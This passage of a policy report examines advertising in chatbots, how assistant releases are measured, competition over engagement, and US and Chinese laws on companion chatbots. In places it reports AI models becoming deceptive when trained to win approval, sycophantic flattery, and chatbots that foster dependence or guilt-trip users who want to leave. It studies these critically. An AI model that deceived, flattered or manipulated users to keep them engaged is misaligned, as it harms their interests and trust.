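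Advertisers see totals for views, clicks, spending and "conversions" (actions such as a purchase or a completed form), but they don't see conversations. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click, and Osmundson (2026), in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*, found advertisers paying from $3 to $22.

Advertisers on ChatGPT also have trouble measuring outcomes beyond clicks. Digiday's *OpenAI's measurement gaps are keeping ChatGPT ads budgets at test level* describes an agency that received completed forms from a campaign while ChatGPT's reports still showed no conversions two weeks later. The same agency counted 20 clicks where ChatGPT reported about 100, though three other firms found no mismatch. Many advertisers won't sign the terms that tracking requires, so they still aim their campaigns at clicks or views. Tests of whether an ad caused a sale were at an early stage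 in October, according to Digiday's *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT ads more measurable*.

Better tracking would help advertisers, but it wouldn't show whether users benefited. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, tracking would have counted a conversion even if the chatbot had exaggerated what a television could do, because the buyer's regret would have come later. Return rates and later surveys of buyers would reveal some of this regret.

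### Anthropic's case against ads

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Its post *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without ads would explore the causes, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. Anthropic argues that even separate, labeled ads reward a company for how much time people spend and how often they return, and that such incentives tend to expand once revenue targets depend on them.

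OpenAI's pledge about time spent doesn't cover return visits, which the company openly tracks. An ad business doesn't need long sessions, though. Evans points out that Google aimed to get people off its site quickly, and a company paid by the click earns nothing from an extra hour of conversation without clicks. But OpenAI also sells ads by the view, and those bring in more money when people see more replies.

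Published figures give a rough estimate of the incentive. An advertising executive told Digiday that ChatGPT gets about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or roughly 900 billion a year. Ad revenue of $1 billion a year works out to about a tenth of a cent per prompt, so a version that led people to send 1% more prompts would earn OpenAI about $10 million a year. If ads brought in $100 billion a year and nothing else changed, the same 1% would be worth $1 billion. Many of those prompts come from people who see no ads, so an extra prompt from a free user is worth more than this average.

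There are already signs of the expansion that Anthropic predicted. OpenAI originally barred ads near sensitive topics, including mental health. It now trains models to distinguish people discussing their own mental health, who get no ads, from people reading about mental illness in general, who might. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI rolls out new visual ad format, measurement tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that OpenAI is also admitting more regulated industries and testing several ads in one response. OpenAI said at the start that it would expand as its safeguards matured, so these changes don't break a promise.

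OpenAI's evidence that ads do no harm is thin. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates. It did not name the metrics or give the size of the test, which had been running for about six weeks. Google's search team needed around three months of exposure to measure how people learned to ignore ads after seeing bad ones.

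Users can't check whether ads affect the answers, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues. An outside tester could partly check this. Free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages, so the tester could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and compare how often the answers recommend advertisers. This would miss any bias trained into the model, because both accounts would probably use the same one.

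Anthropic is an interested party too. It sells subscriptions and enterprise contracts, and its Super Bowl commercials mocked ads in chatbots. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Claude's daily downloads more than tripled between January and their mid-February peak of about 225,000. Anthropic also says that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer", which is an overstatement because a subscription company gains when people return for any reason, including flattery. Anthropic hasn't ruled out ads in the future, and promises to explain why if it changes its mind.

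### What each measure costs

The table shows the estimated cost of comparing two versions of an assistant, using sample sizes from earlier sections. Researchers paid the $1.10, $50 and $22.25 rates, but the hourly wages and the price of a model call are assumptions. The totals exclude recruitment and the company's own staff.

| Measure | What it can detect | Basis | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
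| Sycophancy test with pushback | Large differences in how often the model gives in | 28,000 model calls at 2 cents | $600 |
| Retained code, with an audit | The rate of hidden faults, to within 4 points | 200 hours at $100 | $20,000 |
| Wellbeing trial | 0.10 standard deviations | 1,632 people at $22.25 | $36,000 |
| Learning trial | 0.18 standard deviations | 1,000 students at $50 | $50,000 |
| Task success judged by a model, with human checks | The judge's error rate, to within 7 points | 670 hours at $100 | $67,000 |
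| Delayed ratings from a paid panel | 1 point of endorsement | 67,200 answers at $1.10 | $74,000 |
| Expert review | 5 points in the share of acceptable replies | 4,480 replies at $25 | $112,000 |

The prices in the table are for different degrees of precision, so they don't show which measure is the best value for money. The table omits retention holdouts because their main drawbacks are running an old model for months and delaying improvements for the people in them.

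Everything in the table costs about $360,000 per release, or $1.8 million a year for five releases. That is less than 0.01% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was about $40 billion in August. For a start-up with $2 million in revenue, it would be 90% of revenue. Start-ups will mostly have to use automated tests and their own logs.

If delayed ratings catch one bad release in every 20, each catch has to save about $1.5 million for the ratings to pay for themselves. OpenAI's revenue reaches that amount in about 20 minutes, so cost is a weak excuse for a large company to skip these measures. The delay is a better excuse, and the company may also not want to act on the result.

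### Does helping users raise revenue?

In the invented retention example used earlier, out of 1,000 new users, the current version kept 300 at month 3, the flattering version kept 260 and the dependence-building version kept 380. If everyone who stayed paid $20 a month, a measure that stopped the flattering version would save the company $800 a month. A measure that stopped the dependence-building version would cost it $1,600 a month, even though that version leaves 40 fewer people glad to be using the assistant. The same survey could catch both versions, but it would pay for itself only by stopping the flattering one.

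The best evidence that serving users well brings in more money comes from Google's search engine, not from an AI assistant. Google researchers reported that the business improved after the company halved the ads on its mobile search pages. YouTube also benefited eventually from demoting trashy videos, but in watch time rather than revenue.

OpenAI offers little evidence of its own. Friar reports that revenue grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, in step with the company's computing capacity. But she uses revenue to measure how well OpenAI serves its customers, so the figures can't be used to test whether serving them better raises revenue.

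There is also evidence that a product can earn money from use that doesn't benefit people. Facebook sells ads against visits, including visits by the kind of people who felt better when Allcott's team paid them to stay away. Companion chatbots are more worrying. Apps such as Replika sell subscriptions for an ongoing relationship with a chatbot, so they earn more the longer people stay attached. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot made people more inclined to seek AI companionship but left their emotional health unchanged. The researchers measured intentions, not payments, and didn't test a commercial app, so the trial shows how such revenue could arise but not how much companion apps earn this way.

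An assistant company could test the claim on its own product by comparing, for each past A/B test, the change in delayed endorsement with the change in renewals three months later. If the two moved together across 30 or 40 tests, the company would have a commercial reason to raise endorsement. Tests where the two diverged would be just as useful, because they would show which features bring in money that users regret spending. None of the companies discussed here appears to have published such a comparison.

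### Measures with and without a paying customer

Companies will track renewals and long-run retention without encouragement because both are closely tied to revenue. They will also track retained code, merged changes and resolved support requests, where business customers can see the results and switch providers. Automated sycophancy tests are cheap enough that a company would run them just to avoid another embarrassment like the GPT-4o update.

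Delayed ratings and expert review are more likely to serve as guardrail metrics. They can prevent an expensive mistake, but few customers will pay more for a version that scores a point higher. Some buyers are exceptions. Before signing a contract, a hospital has good reason to ask how clinicians graded an assistant's advice, and it could make a minimum score a condition of renewal.

Wellbeing trials, tests for dependence and unaided learning tests mostly have no paying customer. A user who becomes lonelier may not know why, and may keep paying for the assistant. Companies will sometimes fund this work as research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both run large trials of how chatbots affect people. But funding a trial doesn't commit a company to stopping a profitable release because of the results. Schools could become paying customers for learning tests, because they buy on behalf of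 students and already give exams. Nobody plays a similar role for adults who use a general assistant at home.

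## Competing with rivals that optimize for engagement

A company that is willing to pay for wellbeing trials and delayed ratings may still drop them if a rival that ignores them grows faster. Engagement optimization, or training or designing a product to increase use, can win users in weeks, while any harm may take months to appear. Whether the company can keep these measures and still compete depends largely on what users do once the rival's product disappoints them.

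### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar assistants. Each can judge new versions by a long-term measure, such as delayed endorsement, or switch to engagement. The table gives invented quarterly profits in millions of dollars, with A's listed first.

| | B keeps the long-term measure | B switches to engagement |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the long-term measure | 50, 50 | 35, 60 |
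| A switches to engagement | 60, 35 | 45, 45 |

If B keeps its measure, A earns 60 by switching and 50 by not switching. If B switches, A earns 45 by switching and 35 by not switching. A therefore earns 10 more by switching whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both switch and earn 45 each, although they would have earned 50 each if neither had switched. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The game works this way only if users move to the more engaging product and stay there, the companies can't make a binding agreement, and the complaints and lawsuits that follow a switch cost less than the 10 it brings in.

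Now suppose some users regret moving and go back, taking 15 of the switcher's 60 with them. The switcher then earns 45 and the other company 50. Whatever its rival does, a company now earns 50 by keeping the long-term measure and 45 by switching, so neither switches. In general, if users worth m go back, the switcher earns 60 − m and the other company earns 35 + m. Each company earns more by switching if m is below 10, or one-sixth of the switcher's business, and more by keeping the long-term measure if m is above 10.

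This version requires users to notice that the product is serving them badly, have a better one to go to, and be able to leave easily. If they give up on assistants instead of going to the rival, the company that switches earns 45 and the other stays at 35. Each company then does best by copying the other, so the industry could settle on either kind of measure.

The choice also depends on how quickly disappointed users leave. If they take a year, the switcher gains 10 a quarter for four quarters and then loses 5 a quarter, so its gains are gone three years after the switch. A company that plans one year ahead would therefore switch, while one that plans five years ahead would not.

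In the invented cohort from the earlier retention example, the flattering version of the assistant had lost users by the third month, while the version that built dependence had gained them. User departures may therefore be a reasonable defense against flattery but a poor one against dependence.

### What economic models predict

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, study a similar choice. Each platform picks a level of "addictiveness", d, which makes the service less worthwhile to join but makes an extra hour on it more tempting. The platforms are free and earn money from the hours people spend on them. In one version, a user who spends a hours on a platform gets

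u = 1 − e^(−ρ(a − d))

where ρ sets how quickly extra time loses its value. Suppose the user has 10 hours a week for two platforms and spends all of them. She divides her time so that the last hour is worth the same on each, which gives the first platform

a₁ = (10 + d₁ − d₂) / 2

If neither platform is addictive, each gets 5 hours. If the first raises its addictiveness, d, to 2, it gets 6 hours and its rival gets 4. If the rival does the same, each gets 5 hours again, but the user now benefits from each platform only as much as she used to from 3 hours. This is the same as the first version of the game, with hours in place of profits.

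Competition can also make platforms less addictive. A user with several platforms to choose from loses less by refusing to join one, so each has a reason to be worth joining. Ichihashi and Kim find that competition makes platforms more addictive when the user's hours are fixed, because they can only take time from each other. They also find that when she has time to spare, a platform without rivals would make itself more addictive to capture that time, and competition limits this.

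Companion chatbots probably belong in the first group, since they compete for people's free time. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, reports that one called Linky sends users dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Competition over work tasks should be healthier, because an assistant that writes a spreadsheet formula isn't competing for the user's free time.

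The model also supports charging for access, because platforms that earn only from prices that don't depend on use choose not to make their services addictive. Under some conditions, though, users can still be better off with free platforms. But Ichihashi and Kim assume that users foresee how a service will affect them before they join. A subscriber who doesn't expect to become dependent on a service may renew because of that dependence.

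Economic models of AI competition reach mixed conclusions. In *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), companies compete to give users accurate predictions, and users' welfare rises faster when there are more companies. The paper notes that this requires users to make informed choices. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) finds that more competition doesn't necessarily help users, and cites earlier work in which competition lowered welfare even though each company's predictions had improved.

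*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that competing assistants can serve a user almost as well as a perfectly aligned one if the user's interests are roughly a weighted mix of the companies' goals, with no negative weights. Let U be the user's interests. If one company's goal is U + X and the other's is U − X, where X might be a preference for long answers, an equal mix gives U. But if both companies want return visits, R, for their own sake, their goals might be U + R and U + 2R, and no mix without negative weights removes R. Competition can therefore correct biases that differ between companies, but not one they all share, such as an interest in return visits.

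*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to many users and finds that every user can get a good result if companies tailor their assistants to each user and a similar condition holds for each user. Both papers assume that people respond in their own best interests, and the first describes its analysis as "highly stylized".

A careful company may also change course without copying its rival's methods. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes a case where an app becomes so addictive that its sessions get longer but fewer people open it. Its competitor may respond by showing fewer ads, giving up profit to increase use. Users might welcome that, but the lost profit will make it harder for the company to fund measures that no customer pays for.

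### Experiments with competing models

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained small open models to win over an audience when selling products, campaigning for office and posting news on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people with different backgrounds, who each explained their reactions and picked a message. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the majority's favorite. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think. The trained model then competed against the untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o checked each model's messages for deception.

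| Setting and model | Votes won by the trained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

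Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product listing didn't mention silicone. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more votes while spreading less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive without winning many more votes.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose by about three per thousand. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

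Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They never bought the product, though, so they couldn't find out that a claim was false and go elsewhere. The experiment shows what happens when companies compete for immediate approval, but it leaves out the customer departures that reverse the game's outcome. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, people lowered their ratings of the misleading assistant after they learned the outcome.

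People may also want less flattery than companies fear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 participants make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. In a choice with real stakes, they were also slightly less willing to use it again (p < 0.10).

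The ordinary chatbot was already flattering, making 63% more arguments for what participants were inclined to do than against it, but its users on average moved away from their first inclination. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy. Such a trend would probably have appeared if competition were pushing every company toward flattery.

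Other experiments, by contrast, suggest that sycophancy can attract users. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who compared three versions chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), published in *Science*, found that people who discussed real quarrels with a sycophantic AI were more eager to keep using it and less willing to make up with the other person. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes such results as a "perverse incentive".

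The studies may conflict partly because they compared different things. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the research on quarrels compared a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one, while their own study compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one. Flattery also matters more in a quarrel than in an investment decision. The results are consistent if people like some validation and current assistants already provide about as much as they want. In that case, competition would limit how much flattery grows, but a company that cut it below the level users prefer could still lose them.

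### From GPT-5 to "code red"

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that the changes that made ChatGPT less sycophantic also reduced engagement. It gives no figures, and its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

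In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to the memo with the 5% goal for daily users. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT act like a friend again.

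GPT-5.1 followed in November. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) quotes the company's aim of making ChatGPT "more enjoyable to talk to". Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while Platformer says ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer.

A company can respond to pressure from a rival without resorting to flattery. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT's personalization, speed and reliability, and postponed work on ads, shopping agents and Pulse, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a 'code red' for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Faster, more reliable answers would do well on most of the measures in this report, and delaying Pulse meant fewer unprompted messages for a while.

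The changes in tone after that went back and forth:

- On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.
- On February 10, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone", as OpenAI put it.
- In March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promised fewer refusals and disclaimers and a less "cringe" tone, dropping phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."
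- In May, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a more natural tone and more use of what people had already told ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that the changes could increase people's reliance on it.
- A later update made that model "more fun to talk to" and better at adapting when users push back, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*. Adapting helps if the user is right, and a pushback test would show whether the model also gives in when the user is wrong.

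OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that feedback from people who preferred its warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 0.1% figure understates how much people liked the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, who made up 4% to 5% of users in October. Among subscribers, the share may have been 2% to 2.5%. Some people talked of canceling their subscriptions, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, found others trying to recreate the model.

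The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* (2026) reports that Altman had already told staff in February that ChatGPT was again growing by over 10% a month. The number of weekly users has kept rising since.

The sequence suggests that OpenAI lost ground by adopting a safer model and recovered by making it warmer, but doesn't prove it. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides being less validating, and people also complained that it felt flat. Google released strong new models in the same months. The warmer versions were also faster or more accurate, and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, was growing quickly. Turley's view that the safer model wasn't connecting with users deserves some weight because he could see internal data, but the reports of his message don't include those data.

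It is also unclear whether OpenAI gave up much safety. A model can have a warmer tone without agreeing with users more, and Platformer thought it plausible that GPT-5.2 handled suicide and self-harm better, as OpenAI claimed. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored worse on self-harm than its predecessor, but OpenAI hasn't linked that to tone. The company could answer most of these questions by publishing A/B tests that changed only the warmth of one model and reported retention, sycophancy scores and delayed ratings for each version.

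### Preference leaderboards

A company can use a long-term measure for its own decisions and still have the public judge it by immediate approval. Chatbot Arena shows visitors two replies to the same prompt, asks which is better, and ranks models by the votes. Voters rarely have time to act on an answer before choosing, and they aren't voting as customers who could leave, so the ranking's design excludes users who are later disappointed and leave.

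*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that people's votes can favor replies that agree with them even when those replies are no more truthful. The Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied favored the more agreeable reply by 8.6 points overall. A model that beat an equally accurate rival by that margin would win about 54.3% of votes. On the Elo scale that such rankings commonly use, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, that is worth

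400 × log₁₀(0.543 / 0.457) ≈ 30 points

That assumes agreeableness alone caused the gap, which nobody has shown. Still, a few dozen points can change the order of closely matched models, and companies make the problem worse when they enter several versions and publicize the best one. The pressure is probably strongest on smaller developers, which don't have hundreds of millions of users and need a high rank to get noticed.

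Leaderboard operators could reduce the advantage of agreeable replies by publishing a second ranking adjusted for how agreeable each reply was, much as OpenAI adjusts its health scores for length, and by asking some voters to check the answer and vote again. Until they do, a buyer should read a high rank as evidence of a good first impression.

### What can protect a better measure

Customers who track results notice a bad product within weeks, which makes the second version of the game more likely. This protection has held in parts of the coding market. GitHub stopped optimizing Copilot for acceptance alone and began to count the text programmers kept. Platformer reports that OpenAI hired a chief revenue officer who will probably pursue sales to large businesses, where Anthropic had gained an advantage. AI companies evidently want these customers, although that doesn't show that the customers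 choose by results. The protection failed at the software company that set a target for merged pull requests, because the buyer was tracking the wrong number.

Personalization makes an assistant harder to leave after a year than after a week, so switching costs reduce an engaging product's later losses more than its early gains. If they slowed all movement between assistants equally, both would shrink without changing which is larger. Suppose the engaging product still wins its first 10, but only half of the disappointed users later go back. The company that switched to optimizing for engagement ends up with 52.5 and the other company with 42.5, so it again benefits from the change. Letting people take their history to a rival would help restore the protection that comes from disappointed users leaving.

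Reputational pressure works best against failures that anyone can see. In April 2025, a user mockingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential. Public ridicule helped push OpenAI to withdraw the update behind this response within days, even though users in A/B tests had liked it. The version that replaced it was also too sycophantic, but less obviously, and it remained the default for hundreds of millions of people until August.

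Public anger can also push a company toward the more engaging product, as the protests over GPT-4o did. People who miss a warm chatbot complain, but someone who has slowly stopped calling friends may not connect that with an assistant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who cut back or stopped after noticing flattery, but only users who notice it can respond this way. OpenAI did retire GPT-4o in February 2026 despite the anger, but few people were using it by then, so the company had much less to lose than it had the previous August.

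Shared standards would help most when disappointed users give up on assistants altogether, because each company then does best by matching the other. Ichihashi and Kim reach a similar result when features that hold attention are expensive to build, since platforms could all earn more by agreeing to build fewer of them. But in the first version of the game, each company gains by breaking the agreement, so outsiders have to be able to check compliance. A promise that depends on what rivals do, like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is weaker still. The framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks, but a similar promise about user wellbeing would let the least careful company set the standard for everyone.

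Laws can change the payoffs for every company at once. In the original game, a penalty of more than 10 for switching to engagement makes both companies keep the long-term measure. If regulators or courts catch only one violation in five, the penalty has to exceed 50, which is what a careful company earns in a quarter.

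## Laws on companion chatbots and engagement features

Since late 2025, several US states and China have adopted rules for companion chatbots. Most of these rules control the messages users see and leave companies free to choose what they optimize for.

| Legal tool | Where it appears | Can a company comply and still optimize for engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures, crisis protocols and break reminders | New York, California, Washington, Oregon, China | Yes |
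| Public reports | California, Washington, Oregon | Yes, because the reports cover suicide prevention |
| Bans on particular features | Washington and Oregon, for minors | Mostly, if it blocks certain messages |
| Limits on what the company may aim for | China; a bill that California's governor vetoed | Partly, because retention can stand in for the forbidden aim |
| Safety assessments | China | Yes, though regulators see how long people use the service |

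### Notices and reports in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025 (Nelson Mullins, *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*). It prohibits companies from offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Companies must also remind users at the start of each session and every three hours that they are talking to an AI (Rockland County Business Journal). The state's attorney general enforces the law, and users can't sue under it.

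California's law, SB 243, applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines this as a system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Companies must:

- tell users that the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person might think it was human;
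- publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexual material from those minors.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

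The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, described the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". But the law doesn't ban manipulation as such or mention engagement, so a company could train its chatbot to maximize return visits and still comply.

Break reminders are a weak limit even on time spent. A teenager who talks to a chatbot in five separate one-hour sessions in a day may never see one, depending on what counts as a continuing interaction. The state also doesn't require companies to record how many people stop chatting when they see the reminder.

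From July 2027, companies must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, along with their protocols. The report may include "only the information listed", so a company couldn't use it to disclose retention or dependence. The count is also hard to interpret. If a service grows from 1 million users to 1.5 million while referrals rise from 1,000 to 1,200, the count rises 20% although referrals per user fall from 0.10% to 0.08%. Better detection could also raise the count.

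### Banned features in Washington and Oregon

Washington and Oregon were among the states that passed companion chatbot laws in 2026. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). They limit manipulative ways of keeping people engaged, which Morgan Lewis (2026) notes California's law does not do. These limits protect only minors.

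The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. Its eight examples include prompting a minor to return for companionship, excessive praise designed to foster attachment, discouraging breaks, and simulating loneliness when the user tries to leave. The word "including" introduces the list, so a court could find other techniques unlawful too.

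Complying literally may be difficult because the chatbots in the ImpactBench tests almost always encouraged further engagement. Inviting a 15-year-old to report back after a breakup could count as a prompt to return for emotional support, though most adults would consider it kind.

Under Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), if a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from delivering rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" spent with it. This covers rewards on a variable schedule, which arrive unpredictably, as on a slot machine. The chatbot also can't try to make the user feel guilty for saying goodbye.

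The main question is what "purpose" means when a chatbot's behavior comes from training and nobody wrote it by hand. Suppose a company trains a model on thumbs-up ratings and chooses the candidate with the highest day-7 retention, and that model praises everything teenagers write. The company could say it never intended the praise to hold anyone's attention. A plaintiff would look for internal documents, and a launch dashboard that ranked candidates by minutes of use per teenager would be strong evidence. The law therefore gives companies some reason to change their metrics and a reason to be careful about what they write down.

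A company could keep its metrics and filter out the messages the law forbids. That would remove the crudest tactics, but in Williams and Carroll's experiments, filtering the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

| | New York | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Reminders that the chatbot is an AI | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours, for known minors | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Every 3 hours, for minors |
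| Bans on engagement features | None | None | For minors | For minors |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured users | Injured users and attorney general | Injured users |
| Fixed damages for users | None | $1,000 per violation | None | $1,000 per violation |

Under Oregon's law, sending 5,000 teenagers one guilt-inducing goodbye a month for a year would be 60,000 violations, worth up to $60 million in damages if all of the teenagers could show an injury and sued. A penalty that size would be enough to deter a company from switching to engagement in the two-company game. But few teenagers will sue over a goodbye message, so lawyers would probably have to bring a case for many users at once.

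Washington's law is weaker here. It sets no fixed damages for private lawsuits, according to LexBlog, and the state's consumer protection act lets people sue only over injuries to their "business or property". A teenager who had become lonelier would struggle to show such an injury, though the attorney general can sue without showing one.

More laws are likely. Baker Botts (2026) counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states this year.

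### California's vetoed limit on optimization

AB 1064, which California's legislature passed in September 2025, would have gone further than any of these state laws. It would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. Most of these harms concerned content, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversations. Two others were prioritizing validation of the child's beliefs over accuracy or safety, and optimizing engagement in a way that overrode the bill's other safeguards.

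The rule on validation was close to a legal ban on sycophancy toward children. The rule on engagement was milder than it sounds. Like a guardrail metric, it would have let a company keep retention as its main target as long as the safeguards took priority. The phrase "foreseeably capable" made the bill strict. If one reply in 100,000 wrongly validated a child's belief, a service that sent children 5 million replies a day would produce 50 such replies, and any developer could foresee that, however good its model was.

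Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, the day he signed SB 243. He supported its aim but argued that its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using these products. This objection is persuasive against the capability test but much less so against the rule on engagement. A narrower bill could have kept that rule and replaced the capability test with a measurable limit, such as a maximum rate of sycophantic replies to prompts written by outside testers.

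Attempts to regulate children's chatbots continued after the veto. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, backed a joint ballot proposal that included independent safety audits. Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB243* (2025) lists three more California bills on companion chatbots: SB 300, SB 867 on toys and AB 2023 on children. None of the titles indicates a limit on optimization, so a company with young users should check each bill's current text and status. A New York State Senate bill that reached its third reading would prohibit AI companion features considered unsafe for minors.

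### Federal bills and the FTC

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the best-known federal proposal, the GUARD Act, in October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee. As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and frequently remind users that the chatbot is an AI. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

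The bill would keep minors away from companion chatbots without changing how companies build them, so adults could still use companions trained to maximize return visits. This is typical of the 2025 proposals, most of which focused on transparency, safety protocols and young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has asked more useful questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots, according to a briefing by the Oregon Legislature. The orders don't require companies to start measuring anything, but a company that had never tested for dependence would have to admit that to the regulator.

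### China's rules on dependence

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on July 15, 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public. A Japanese translation of the full text, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows how much further they reach than the US laws. The main provisions on engagement are:

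- **Article 8:** services may not excessively pander to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships.
- **Article 10:** providers may not make it a service goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or induce addiction or dependence.
- **Article 18:** providers must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, and must show prominent notices to anyone who seems overly dependent.
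- **Article 19:** providers must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to prevent it.

These provisions protect adults as well as children. Article 14 also bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Fudan University comparison of China's draft rules with the New York and California laws, argues that the American approach lets users decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Washington and Oregon laws have since narrowed that difference, but only for minors.

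Article 10 comes closest of these laws to regulating a metric, but a company could comply with its wording and still make users dependent. In the earlier cohort example, a company that aimed only for retention would choose the version that builds dependence, even if it had never adopted dependence as a goal.

Article 8 partly closes this gap because it covers effects as well as aims. But it seems to require proof that pandering caused dependence and that real relationships suffered. A regulator relying on the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found more attachment but no measurable social harm, would probably find no violation.

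Article 16 may affect training more directly, because it requires providers to get a user's separate consent before training on conversations that contain sensitive personal information. Without that consent, a company can't use those conversations to train a reward model, but it can still run A/B tests on retention and release the version that retains the most users.

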